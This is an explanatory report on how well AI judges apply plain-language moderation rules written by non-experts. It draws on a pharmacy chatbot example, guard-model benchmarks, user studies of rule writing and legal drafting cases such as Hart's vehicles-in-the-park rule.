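# How reliable are plain-language policy rules written by non-experts for AI judges?

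## How a plain-language rule becomes a verdict

A plain-language policy rule is an instruction in ordinary words, such as "do not recommend investments", that a language model applies to single messages, answers or actions. Companies, forums and small businesses write such rules to control what an AI system may tell people, or what people may post. The deployer (some companies say "operator") is the person or organisation that puts the system into use and writes the rules. The policy is the deployer's whole text. The judge is a language model that receives the policy and a case, such as a chatbot's answer and the conversation before it, and returns a verdict such as "allowed" or "violation". Software then lets the answer through, blocks it, or flags it for a person to check. Many judges are general-purpose models with a suitable prompt, while others are guard models, trained specially for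 screening.

Older moderation software learns a policy from labelled examples rather than from its text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how developers build a traditional classifier by collecting thousands of examples, labelling each one safe or unsafe under a written policy, and training on the labels, so that the classifier has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common. Changing the policy then requires retraining. With a judge, the deployer edits a sentence and the next verdict follows the new text. But thousands of labelled examples contain a good deal of information about what the author wanted, including odd cases that nobody thought to write down. Without those examples, the author has to convey all of this through the wording of the policy.

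### A pharmacy's rule

Suppose a small pharmacy puts a chatbot on its website. The owner knows medicines well but has never written anything for an AI system. The owner worries that a customer will take the wrong dose because of something the chatbot says, and so types one rule into the policy field: "Do not discuss dosages unless the customer has a prescription or a pharmacist has approved it." Each time the chatbot drafts an answer, an AI judge reads the rule, the conversation and the draft. If the verdict is "violation", the customer gets a stock message with the shop's phone number instead of the draft.

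Software for building AI agents now commonly includes a field for rules like this. Google Cloud's *Guardrails* documents an agent builder in which a deployer can write a rule as natural-language instructions and choose what a violation triggers: a fixed reply, a transfer to another agent, or a freshly generated response. ElevenLabs, a company known for AI voices, sends an agent's responses to a lightweight model, which checks them against the deployer's rule and returns block or allow. One of its sample rules, that a healthcare receptionist should not give medical advice, is close to the pharmacy's. OutSystems' *New agent guardrail policies* (2026) announced an August release that lets system administrators on the company's software platform describe a forbidden topic in plain language once and have it apply to every agent in the organisation.

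Amazon's equivalent is narrower, and the pharmacy's rule would not fit it. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* limits the definition of a forbidden topic to 200 characters and warns deployers against including instructions or exceptions. The pharmacy's rule is short enough at 94 characters, but it is an instruction with two exceptions. The owner would have to reduce it to a topic, such as "advice about how much of a medicine to take", and drop everything from "unless" onwards.

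The verdict also depends on settings outside the rule. According to Google Cloud's code reference for its policy check, the judge considers only the last ten messages by default, and the check skips short utterances. With these defaults, if a customer mentions a prescription in the first message and asks about the dose in the twelfth, the judge won't take the prescription into account. Neither better wording nor a better judge would fix a wrong verdict caused by that missing information.

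### What gpt-oss-safeguard does with a policy

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of guard models that anyone may download, run and modify. The two versions, 120b and 20b, are named for their rough size in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). According to OpenAI's model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, both are fine-tuned versions of the company's general-purpose gpt-oss models, and the larger one fits on a single high-end graphics processor.

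An AI judge receives a policy and the content to classify under it. Triton AI, a service at the University of California San Diego, publishes a minimal working example. Its policy has one rule, that a request for credentials or secret keys is a violation, and an instruction about the format of the reply. The content to classify is a message asking for a production API key, a password that one program uses to get into another. The policy allows the judge to reply with either a 1 and the category "secrets" or a 0 and no category. The pharmacy's owner could adapt this example by replacing the rule with the dosage rule and renaming the category.

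Before giving a verdict, the model writes out a chain of thought in which it works through the policy and the case. Deployers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, with higher settings being more thorough but slower. They can also read the reasoning afterwards to see how the model reached its verdict. However, OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the chains of thought can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy. The pharmacy's owner might find the judge citing a requirement that isn't in the rule. The model only classifies the case, and the deployer decides what to do with the verdict.

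The design comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when the label it gave to content under a policy matched the judgment of human experts. It is unclear how well that skill carries over to a rule written by a non-expert, such as a shopkeeper. The approach also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to find the content that needs a closer look, but safety reasoning has still used up to 16% of total computing power in some launches.

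Other judges handle the middle step differently. Some developers train guard models on policies that vary from case to case, as in *AdaGuard* (2026). A newer type of judge writes no reasoning. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes a "decision model" that TypeSafe AI unveiled in September 2026. Given a yes/no question about a text, the model returns a number between 0 and 1 for its confidence that the answer is yes. In October, Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) introduced an open-weight model of the same type, which takes a deployer's criteria in plain language and answers many policy questions in one pass. A pharmacy that used such a model would have to choose the number at which to block an answer, and would have no reasoning to consult when a verdict looked odd.

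### How often the verdicts are right

OpenAI's main test gave each model several policies at once and asked for a label under every one of them.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the safeguard tuning | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the safeguard tuning | 32.1% |

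These numbers understate how accurate the models are on a single policy, because a case counts as correct only if the model's labels match the reference labels under every policy it was given. OpenAI does not report how many policies each case involved, so outsiders cannot convert 46.3% into a success rate for a single policy. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, 46.3% overall would correspond to about 86% on each; with ten policies, it would correspond to about 93%. Errors are probably not independent, so these figures are only illustrations. The table does show that the tuning helps, by nearly 14 points for the larger model, and that a small specialised judge can beat a much bigger general one at this task.

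The advantage is smaller on two public datasets. OpenAI reports F1 scores for these, which combine the share of flagged items that deserved a flag with the share of deserving items that got one. On OpenAI's own 2022 moderation dataset, the 120b model scored 82.9% and its untuned counterpart scored 80.4%. On ToxicChat, a collection of user queries to a chatbot, they scored 79.3% and 76.7%, while gpt-5-thinking scored 81.0%. The ToxicChat result is more relevant here because the policy was a short hand-written prompt, about as long as one a pharmacy owner might write. But the prompt was adapted from OpenAI's internal policies, so its wording drew on the work of people with a lot of practice. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform a judge that reasons directly from the policy.

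An outside test produced a similar figure with a different method. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave judges a conversation and a policy of about 16 separate rules, on average five or six of them violated, and asked for the exact set of violated rules. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b got the whole set right in 38.6% of cases and the general-purpose GPT-5.5 in 54.0%. When the researchers added rules that depend on one another through exceptions and extra conditions, GPT-5.5 fell to 35.3% and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b to 2.0%. The pharmacy's rule also has an exception, but one sentence with an "unless" is far easier to apply than the 29 or so rules in those longer policies. Language models wrote all the SafePyramid policies, and human experts reviewed a sample of the cases, so neither this test nor OpenAI's measures how well judges apply a rule written by someone without training.

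### Four ways to get a wrong verdict

An accuracy score also combines largely unrelated failures. The pharmacy's rule can go wrong at four points between what the owner intends and what the customer sees.

A rule's wording may not match what its author intended. Suppose a customer asks how many ibuprofen tablets the packet allows in a day, and the chatbot repeats the label. The customer has no prescription and no pharmacist has approved the answer, so it violates the rule and a perfect judge would block it, even though the owner would have been glad to send it. The rule can also allow answers the owner doesn't want. If a customer with a prescription for a blood thinner asks whether to double up after a missed tablet, the rule lets the chatbot answer, though the owner would much rather leave the question to a pharmacist. Experienced rule writers have this problem too. In March 2026 OpenAI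 published ready-made policies about risks to teenagers, partly because "even experienced teams often struggle" to turn safety goals into precise rules (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

The text can also have several readings. The rule doesn't say whether the prescription must be for the medicine under discussion, so someone with a prescription for antibiotics who asks about sleeping tablets could get either verdict. The last word of the rule, "it", could mean the dosage or the act of discussing it. Two careful pharmacists could disagree here without either making a mistake. A judge that picks one reading hasn't made a mistake either, but it has settled a question that the owner probably didn't notice leaving open.

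A judge can also misapply a clear rule. Suppose a customer writes, "I don't have a prescription, how many milligrams should I take?" and the chatbot names a dose with no pharmacist involved. No reading of the rule permits that, but a judge might return "allowed" because the word "prescription" appears in the conversation. Zhang and colleagues traced errors on separate rules to their causes and found that this kind of failure was common. Models matched keywords without checking who was speaking or whether the statement was negated. GPT-5.5, for example, could treat a claim the chatbot had attributed to someone else as the chatbot's own.

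Finally, the judge may vary at random. If the owner submits the same conversation under the same rule twice, the judge may return "violation" the first time and "allowed" the second.

The owner can't tell from a single wrong verdict which of these happened, but the right fix depends on the cause. Rewriting the rule can help when the text misses the owner's intention or has several readings. It is a poor fix when the judge overlooks the word "don't", and rewriting a good rule after one random error can make things worse. The causes can also interact, since verdicts can vary more at random when "it" has two possible readings than when the answer is obvious.

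### Measuring instability and disagreement

Random variation is the easiest of the four to measure, because it only requires running the same prompt again. The share of verdicts that change is called jitter. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) measured it in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* by running every prompt three times at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always choose its most probable next word. For each conversation, they calculated the fraction of the three possible pairs of runs that disagreed, then averaged over all conversations. For example, if a conversation gets "allowed", "allowed" and "violation", two of its three pairs disagree.

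Jitter matters because it contaminates every other comparison. Suppose the pharmacy's owner rewords the rule without changing what it permits, runs 100 conversations under both versions, and finds that 12 verdicts flip, meaning that they change although the case is the same. It would be natural to blame the new wording for all 12. But if 5 in 100 verdicts flip on a plain rerun of the old wording, the rewording accounts for only 7 points. That difference is the excess flip rate:

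excess flip rate = flip rate after rewording − jitter = 12% − 5% = 7 percentage points

Weng and colleagues decided in advance to treat an excess above 5 points as practically significant, so the pharmacy's 7-point excess would be a concern. The subtraction uses only rates, so it can't identify which 7 of the 12 conversations flipped because of the wording. The result is evidence about the judge only if the two versions of the rule mean the same thing, since a rewording that drops an exception should change some verdicts.

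Comparing two different judges needs another correction. Say two models each apply the pharmacy's rule to the same 100 conversations, each flags 10 of them, and their verdicts agree on 90. That sounds like near-consensus, but most conversations are harmless, and judges that rarely flag anything will agree most of the time whatever they do. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, takes out the agreement to expect by chance. If each judge scattered its 10 flags at random, both would flag a given conversation with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes 0.82 in total. Kappa divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

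kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The flag counts show why 0.44 is the fairer description. The totals imply that the judges flagged 5 of the same conversations and 5 more each on their own, so they agreed on a third of the 15 conversations that at least one of them flagged. A judge that allowed everything would also agree with either of them on 90 conversations, but its kappa would be 0.

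Jitter, excess flip rate and kappa are practical because nobody has to know the right verdict to compute them, but for the same reason they cannot detect a rule that doesn't express what its author intended. A judge could have no jitter and no excess flips, agree with every other judge, and still block the ibuprofen answer every time. To find such errors, the owner needs a labelled test set, which is a collection of cases whose correct verdicts the owner has decided in advance.

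## How people without safety training write rules

A rule can match its author's intention only if the author has one. The pharmacy's owner doesn't want customers to take the wrong dose, but may have no settled view on ibuprofen packets or missed tablets until a customer asks about them. Studies of people who write instructions for language models suggest that this is common, and that people learn what they want partly by watching the model get it wrong. Few of these studies concern safety policies and none concerns shopkeepers, so it is worth checking who wrote the instructions in each one.

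### Thirty-seven students filter YouTube comments

The most direct evidence comes from a study of people who had never programmed. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, recruited 37 students, most of them undergraduates, through the mailing lists of non-computing departments at two American universities. Each imagined being a YouTube creator whose viral videos on gun control had drawn many comments. Participants first read 100 real comments and marked each one "keep" or "remove" according to their own taste. The study scored each participant's filter against these labels, so it measured how well the filter matched its own author's wishes. Most accuracy tests instead measure agreement with someone else's labels.

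The participants then built three filters in random order, with 15 minutes for each. For one, they labelled example comments to train a conventional classifier. For another, they wrote keyword rules, such as one to remove any comment that contains both the name of a political party and the word "kill". For the third, they described unwanted comments in plain language, with optional examples, and a November 2023 version of GPT-4 decided which comments fitted the description. The third filter is an AI judge applying a policy, although the policy is about taste rather than safety.

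The table shows how the plain-language filters compared with the other two after 15 minutes, in percentage points. Recall is the share of unwanted comments that a filter removed, and precision is the share of removed comments that the filter's author wanted removed.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language minus keyword rules | +0.1 | −2.3 | +23.2 | +10.5 |
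| Plain language minus labelling | −0.3 | +7.4 | +20.5 | +14.1 |

Only the differences in recall and F1 are statistically significant. The average participant wanted to remove 35 of the 100 comments, so a 23-point rise in recall means that the plain-language filter caught roughly 8 more unwanted comments than the keyword rules did. Since accuracy stayed level, it must also have removed about 8 more comments that the participant wanted to keep. The plain-language filters were therefore broader, but no better at telling wanted from unwanted comments. Someone clearing insults off a page may be happy with that trade. In the pharmacy, each wrong removal means that a customer gets a stock message instead of the chatbot's useful answer.

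Writing in plain language was also fast. On average, participants reached 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes and 95% of their best recall within seven. They reviewed 53 comments along the way, compared with 133 when labelling and 127 when writing keyword rules. Progress stopped after that, and precision, which had risen slightly in the first two minutes and then dipped, stayed flat. Participants tended to spend the remaining time adding new categories of unwanted comment, because making an existing category more specific took more thought.

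### Where the descriptions stopped improving

Many of the complaints were about degree. One participant couldn't get the model to separate threats from comments that merely contained "shoot" or "kill". Another found that it treated calling someone a fool much like a serious attack. A third had asked the filter to remove harmful descriptions and couldn't explain why it deleted "Jessica is the best". Participants also pasted offending comments into their descriptions as examples, but the filter still left those comments up.

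Some requests could not have worked however they were worded. One participant wanted to remove irrelevant comments, but the model received only the comments, with no information about the video. Another participant's description, which targeted self-promotion "unrelated to the current conversation", had the same problem. Both participants seem to have pictured a moderator looking at the whole page. The pharmacy's owner could easily make the same mistake and write a rule about prescriptions without knowing that the judge receives only the last ten messages.

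When general descriptions failed, participants turned to keywords and examples. Some listed the exact insults to remove, hoping that the model would catch misspellings without extending the list to milder words. Four put more than five example comments into their descriptions. Participants had no clear favourite among the three systems for real-life use. Labelling felt easiest to people who could recognise an unwanted comment but not define one, and keywords suited those who wanted to avoid one particular topic. Plain language suited people whose preferences were already general and well defined, so a product that accepts only written rules works best for them.

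Part of this is due to the 2023 model, which Wang and colleagues had judge ten comments at a time to keep waiting times short. A current judge would probably not delete the remark about Jessica. A better judge would help less with the plateau, because much of the difficulty was in putting fine distinctions into words. Participants had some help with the wording, since they could press a button to have the model rephrase their descriptions.

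*Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025), a follow-up study, describes a tool to help users revise their filters. It looks for comments on which the model's verdicts vary, asks the user to label them, and then proposes edits for the user to accept or reject. All 16 social-media users in a lab experiment preferred this method to a fully automatic optimiser, although the resulting filters performed about equally well. The method gave them control over the changes and text they could understand. Ten YouTube creators then used it on their own comments for three weeks, and all built a varied set of filters.

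### Fixing one conversation at a time

People had also worked from single examples earlier, when designing chatbots with GPT-3-era models. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) gave people without AI expertise a prototype tool for writing a chatbot's instructions and testing them systematically, but the participants mostly tried things as they occurred to them. The paper describes two barriers: expectations carried over from instructing other people, and a tendency to overgeneralise from limited evidence.

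Both are easy to picture in the pharmacy. A new assistant who hears "don't discuss dosages" will understand that reading out the label on a packet is fine, or will ask. The owner has given instructions like that for years and they have worked, so there is little reason to expect trouble from the same sentence in a policy field. As for overgeneralising, users in the 2023 study threw out potentially good prompts after a single failure, according to a summary by Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*

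Patching one failure can also cause another. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier findings on how this happens. People who write instructions with a single scenario in mind may make them so loose that the model can't distinguish importantly different situations, or so specific that they work for little else. Each edit can also break cases that worked before, and people don't notice because they don't recheck them. Suppose a customer complains about the blocked ibuprofen question and the owner adds, "You may give the dose of ibuprofen." Questions about paracetamol stay blocked, and the chatbot may now tell a customer on blood thinners how much ibuprofen to take, which is dangerous advice that the old rule would have stopped.

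Shankar and colleagues also cite earlier work in which even developers and machine-learning academics drew sweeping conclusions from a handful of outputs, including after they had set up an automated evaluation.

### Criteria that appear only during grading

People who write rules carefully and test them on many cases run into a different difficulty. Shankar and colleagues watched nine industry practitioners, who all used language models in their products, set up automatic checks on a model's output. The model had to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The practitioners chose or wrote criteria for a good answer and graded some answers good or bad. A tool called EvalGen then picked the automatic checks that agreed best with their grades.

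Participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but they also worked out their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and they reinterpreted the criteria they already had. For example, two participants required the extracted entities to be proper nouns and at first failed any answer that contained an exception. After seeing how often exceptions occurred, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said another participant, who was wondering what to do about hashtags.

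The hashtags also show that people can mean different things by the same sentence. All nine participants had a criterion that the output should contain no entities with hashtags. One meant that "#Nike" should not count as an entity at all, while another wanted the model to extract "Nike" without the symbol. The software gave both the same check for the hashtag character, which suited only the second participant. The first had worked out the stricter meaning only after grading several answers.

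Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging outputs. If so, the pharmacy owner couldn't finish the dosage rule before judging some outputs, however carefully it was worded. That is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people and one task. A rule against revealing passwords probably drifts very little, because its author can picture nearly every violation in advance. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) support a milder version of the conclusion in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They asked ten professionals and ten lay users in nutrition and maths teaching to write criteria for a model's answers, first from the question alone and then after reading three answers. The criteria drifted here too, and after reading the answers people tended to write about features they had just seen in them.

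Drift also affects the labels in a test set, so they depend partly on when their author assigned them. Some of the practitioners went back and changed earlier grades. One gave an answer a bad grade only to stay consistent with previous grades, despite believing the answer was fine.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) lists several evaluation tools that expect users to state their criteria at the start. *PolicyPad* (2025), a study run in partnership with OpenAI, followed domain experts for 15 weeks as they drafted policies for language models. These experts began instead by sorting example mental-health queries into categories. A shopkeeper writing a policy usually has no such collection of examples to start from.

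### What a model assumes when the rule is silent

The model fills in whatever the prompt's writer leaves out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task. They then checked how often the output met the stated requirements and how often it met the omitted ones.

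Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. Still, in 41.1% of cases a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, which the researchers counted as guessing it. Models guessed 70.7% of requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of conditional requirements (those that apply only in some situations), such as warning travellers about the weather.

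Much of what the pharmacy's owner would want to add is conditional, such as referring the customer to a pharmacist if the question is about a child or if the customer takes a blood thinner. The figure for conditional requirements suggests that these are the requirements a model is least likely to supply unprompted. The evidence is indirect, because researchers wrote the prompts and the models were producing text, whereas a judge has to return a verdict on existing text.

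Rule writers may also ask for things a model would do anyway, such as "be friendly and clear", and leave out the unusual cases it would get wrong. Yang and colleagues took some of their requirements from prompts that companies and developers had published, and models met 65.2% of those requirements without being told to.

A model that guesses an unstated requirement correctly can also stop doing so after an update. When the researchers compared successive versions of the same model, performance on 5.9% of unstated requirements dropped by more than 20%, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o, from May to August 2024, made it 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt hadn't asked for it. If a provider updates a model without notice, the model's behaviour could change even though the deployer's policy has not.

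Writing everything down also causes problems. As Yang and colleagues put more requirements into one prompt, the models followed the stated ones less reliably, with drops of up to 19%. Those models date from 2024 and newer ones handle long instructions better, but GPT-5.5 still struggled with the long, interlinked policies that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2026. Yang and colleagues got better results by leaving out requirements the model already met by default. This improved performance by 4.8% on average and could shorten the prompts by 43%, but the prompt writer needs tests to find out which requirements are safe to omit.

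Models seldom ask about an incomplete instruction, as a person might. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reviews one study in which people were 15 times more likely than models to ask follow-up questions, and another in which models showed little uncertainty about sentences that left important things unspecified. A judge in a setup like the pharmacy's couldn't ask anyway, because the software expects a verdict.

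*Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (2024) had language models check posts against the rules of independently run social-media servers. When a server's rules amounted to little more than "be good", the models could fall back on generally accepted standards of good behaviour. That may be harmless on many servers, but some operators had deliberately set few rules to encourage free speech. On their servers, the model would be enforcing norms that the operators had chosen not to adopt.

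People can learn to leave out fewer requirements when they write instructions. In a randomised experiment with 30 novices, *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (2024) compared ordinary prompt-engineering lessons with practice in stating requirements clearly and completely. Those who practised stating requirements improved by 20%, compared with 1% for the others. Automatic prompt optimisation could not close the gap. The tasks were complex, such as building a trip-advice chatbot, so it is unclear whether the same practice would improve rules for an AI judge.

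### What a community's rules lose in a prompt

Volunteer moderators of online forums were writing rules for one another long before anyone gave those rules to a model. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) describes an early attempt in which researchers gave a model the rules of nine subreddits (communities on the discussion site Reddit). The model cleared 92% of acceptable posts but caught only 43% of violations. It was weak by current standards, which may explain much of the result. The moderators may also have been applying criteria that weren't in the written rules.

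*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) argues that moderators always apply more than the written rules. In a self-governing community, moderators discuss difficult posts, members appeal decisions, and the shared understanding of a rule shifts as the community changes. Once a model applies the rules, the prompt has to contain everything these discussions and appeals used to supply. Moderators handle fewer cases and gradually lose the knowledge they gained from them. Members may not know what the prompt contains, because some moderators keep it private for fear of helping people evade it. The community might also start to reword its rules to suit the software, so that its norms depend partly on what a model can process. The instructions of the company that built the model also take priority over the community's prompt, so a rule that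 looks firm is only one of several instructions. Neumann and colleagues would let models assist moderators but not replace them.

This short position paper doesn't measure any of these losses, but its point about lost knowledge fits well with criteria drift. If people work out what a rule means by judging cases, a community that hands the judging to an AI will learn less about its own rules, and the prompt will keep the meaning it had when someone wrote it.

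There is also a case for letting communities edit the rules directly. Neumann and colleagues acknowledge the appeal of adapting a rule by changing a sentence, and Kuo and colleagues add that the usual alternative isn't very democratic either. Many communities depend on bots built by outsiders who don't know them, or by the few members who can program. On Wikipedia, bots that technically minded volunteers built to undo vandalism also discouraged new contributors, which wider consultation might have prevented.

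Kuo and colleagues designed Botender to keep the discussion. Members propose a change to a bot's instructions in plain language. Botender then generates concrete situations and shows what the bot would do in each, and members vote and argue before the change goes live. In an online experiment, participants found these situations more useful than standard test cases for spotting improvements and bringing out disagreements. Six communities on the chat platform Discord then used Botender for five days and adapted their bots to their own needs. Five days is too short to tell whether members would keep discussing cases after the novelty wore off. Discussing a change beforehand also doesn't help a member who later wants to appeal a removal.

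Disagreement is a problem for any shared rule. In the YouTube experiment, the majority for keeping or removing a comment was at most 75% for half of the comments. A single author can decide what a rule is supposed to mean, but a community may have to negotiate its meaning, and the AI judge is given only the resulting sentence.

### No direct comparison of experts and non-experts

No known experiment measures how much worse untrained authors do than safety specialists. It would need the same judge to decide the same cases under policies written by each group, and the result could depend on the answer key. Scoring each policy against its author's own labels would measure how well people express their own intentions, while scoring every policy against one shared key would measure how well they express a goal someone else set. Specialists might be much better at one of these and barely better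 at the other.

The closest evidence comes from Szymanski and colleagues, who compared criteria from five dietitians and five maths teachers with criteria from lay users who had received help from people in those professions. For a question about breakfast cereals, one dietitian wanted the answer to recommend products with less than 20% of the recommended daily amount of added sugar and at least 10% of the fibre. A lay user wanted it to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. For weight loss, a dietitian ruled out naming specific diets such as the ketogenic one, while a lay user asked for examples of foods high in protein and low in sugar. In general, lay users cared more about layout and plain language. The dietitians' criteria look easier to apply and more relevant to safety, but the researchers sorted the criteria by theme, which doesn't show whether a judge would reach better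 verdicts with the dietitians' criteria.

The ten professionals in that study were experts in the subject, but none had ever written evaluation criteria for a language model, and only one of the lay users had. The pharmacy's owner is more like the dietitians, and probably knows which medicines and thresholds matter but has no practice writing for a judge.

Scores from separate studies can't replace the missing experiment. *Policy Maps* (2024) reports 85.8% accuracy on ten concepts that participants wrote with a tool for designing AI policies. That figure can't be fairly compared with the results of the YouTube study because the cases were different, the concepts were mostly broad topics such as "animal cruelty", and one of the researchers, not the people who wrote the concepts, decided the correct labels.

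Most accuracy figures for AI judges come from policies written by specialists or language models, and nobody knows how much lower the figures would be for policies written by untrained authors. The difference could be small, since experienced teams also struggle to write precise rules, or large, since the novices improved so much after a little practice in stating requirements. For the same reason, nobody can say how much the pharmacy would gain by replacing its own sentence with a ready-made expert policy.

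## Ambiguity, vagueness and gaps: what legal drafting shows

Lawyers have been writing rules for strangers to apply for far longer than anyone has written them for AI judges. The failures of legal rules are also better documented, because people go to court over them. These cases show that professional drafters write unclear text too, and that text can be unclear in several ways. The pharmacy's owner needs to tell these apart, because a fix for one may not help with another.

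Legal vocabulary helps only somewhat. Courts define a provision as ambiguous if it has more than one reasonable interpretation, but, as the legal writer Bryan Garner points out in *Ambiguity in Law*, they are reluctant to call the text before them ambiguous. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Vagueness and Ambiguity* (2010), an introduction for law students, distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. An ambiguous text has two or more distinct meanings, while a vague one uses a concept whose application is indefinite in some cases.

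### Two meanings or a blurred edge

The standard example of an ambiguous word is the ship's name Peerless. In the 1860s an English buyer agreed to purchase cotton arriving from Bombay on the Peerless. Two ships of that name sailed from India that year, one in October and one in December. The price of cotton fell before the second ship arrived, and the buyer refused the delivery. The court ruled that there was no contract because the two sides had different ships in mind. Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, note that this kind of ambiguity is easy to recognise once it comes to light.

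The pharmacy's owner would create a similar problem by writing "Do not discuss drugs with anyone under 18." If "drugs" means illegal drugs, the chatbot is allowed to tell a 16-year-old about hay fever tablets, but if it means medicines, the judge should block that answer. The owner can fix the rule by replacing the word "drugs".

A sentence can also have two meanings even when every word in it is clear. Maine's overtime law used to exempt workers who did certain jobs with perishable food, and its list of jobs ended with "packing for shipment or distribution". A dairy's delivery drivers distributed milk but didn't pack it, so they were owed overtime only if the phrase described packing, whether for shipment or for distribution, and didn't list distribution as a separate job. In *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* (2017), a federal appeals court found good arguments for both readings. The dairy argued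 that "distribution" had to be the last item because the list had no "or" before "packing". The drivers replied that every other job on the list ended in "-ing", unlike "distribution". A comma before "or" would have removed the ambiguity. The court ruled for the drivers because Maine interprets its wage laws generously towards workers. The legislature later rewrote the list with semicolons.

A pharmacy's version might be "Do not discuss children's doses or side effects." If an adult asks whether a tablet causes drowsiness, the rule bans the answer if it covers all side effects, but permits it if "children's" applies to both nouns. Defining "side effects" would not help. The owner would have to write "side effects or children's doses" to ban discussion of all side effects, or "children's doses or children's side effects" to ban only discussion of those in children.

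A vague word, unlike an ambiguous one, has only one meaning, but it can be unclear what the word covers. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. It plainly applies to a car, but Hart asked whether it also applies to bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. People who know what a vehicle is can still disagree about roller skates. Hart called this feature of general words their open texture. However clear a word is in ordinary cases, there will be doubtful cases too, including some that the rule's author couldn't have foreseen. Electric scooters, for example, would have been hard to foresee when Hart published his example in 1958.

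"Do not discuss doses of strong painkillers" has the same problem. Morphine is a strong painkiller and paracetamol isn't, but tablets that combine paracetamol with a little codeine might or might not count. The owner could replace the phrase with a list of medicines. That would settle whether the rule covers those tablets, but someone would have to update the list when the shop stocked a new product.

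Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher who disagreed with Hart, asked what should happen if veterans wanted to mount a working military truck in the park as a memorial. A truck is obviously a vehicle, but the rule's author probably didn't want to keep out memorials. The blocked answer about the ibuprofen packet is a similar case. The wording clearly covers it, so the owner has to change what the rule forbids rather than make the wording more precise.

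In everyday speech, "vague" can also mean "not specific enough". Soames (2010), in *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation*, recalls telling a benefits officer that both of the family's children were over 21, and being told this was "too vague". "Over 21" has a sharp boundary, but the officer needed exact ages because some children qualify for insurance until they turn 26. "Take care with dosages" is inadequate mainly in this sense, because it leaves out what the chatbot should do.

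### Gaps and collisions

A policy can be clear and still not cover the case at hand. In 1882 a young man in New York poisoned his grandfather, whose will left him most of the estate. The state's laws on wills had no provision for an heir who murdered the person who made the will. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), the court refused to let the grandson inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from their own crime. Two judges dissented because they thought the will was valid under the law as written and the court should not add an exception.

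Suppose the pharmacy's policy is "You may give adults the dose on the label. Never give doses for babies." A parent then asks about a ten-year-old. The AI judge might allow whatever the policy doesn't forbid, or forbid whatever it doesn't allow, but the policy includes neither rule. The dispute in *Riggs* was similar, except that the New York judges had to publish and sign their reasons.

Two clear rules can also require opposite things. A 1934 US law gave Native Americans preference for jobs at the Bureau of Indian Affairs, and a 1972 law banned racial discrimination in federal employment. The Supreme Court upheld the preference in *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), partly because a general law does not normally override an earlier, more specific one. The pharmacy's owner might write "Always answer questions about products we sell" and, further down, "Do not discuss dosages." If a customer asks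 how much of the shop's own cough syrup to take, the courts' convention gives little guidance because neither rule is obviously more specific. The owner could resolve the conflict by adding one sentence on which rule takes priority.

### Precise rules and open standards

Legal scholars would not advise the owner to make everything as precise as possible. Their usual starting point is Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). In Kaplow's terms, a rule settles what is permitted before anyone acts, as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour does. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves that to whoever decides the case afterwards. Kaplow treats the choice between them mainly as an economic one. A rule takes more work to write, because someone has to research the right number in advance. A standard takes more work to use, because people have to guess how it will apply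 to them and courts have to work out its content each time.

Whether a precise rule saves time therefore depends heavily on the number of cases. Suppose a pharmacist would need ten hours (600 minutes) to write a precise table of permitted answers, while an open standard would take three minutes of a pharmacist's time per doubtful question. The table would start to save time after 600 / 3 = 200 doubtful questions. A busy chatbot would reach that number quickly, but at two questions a year it would take a century.

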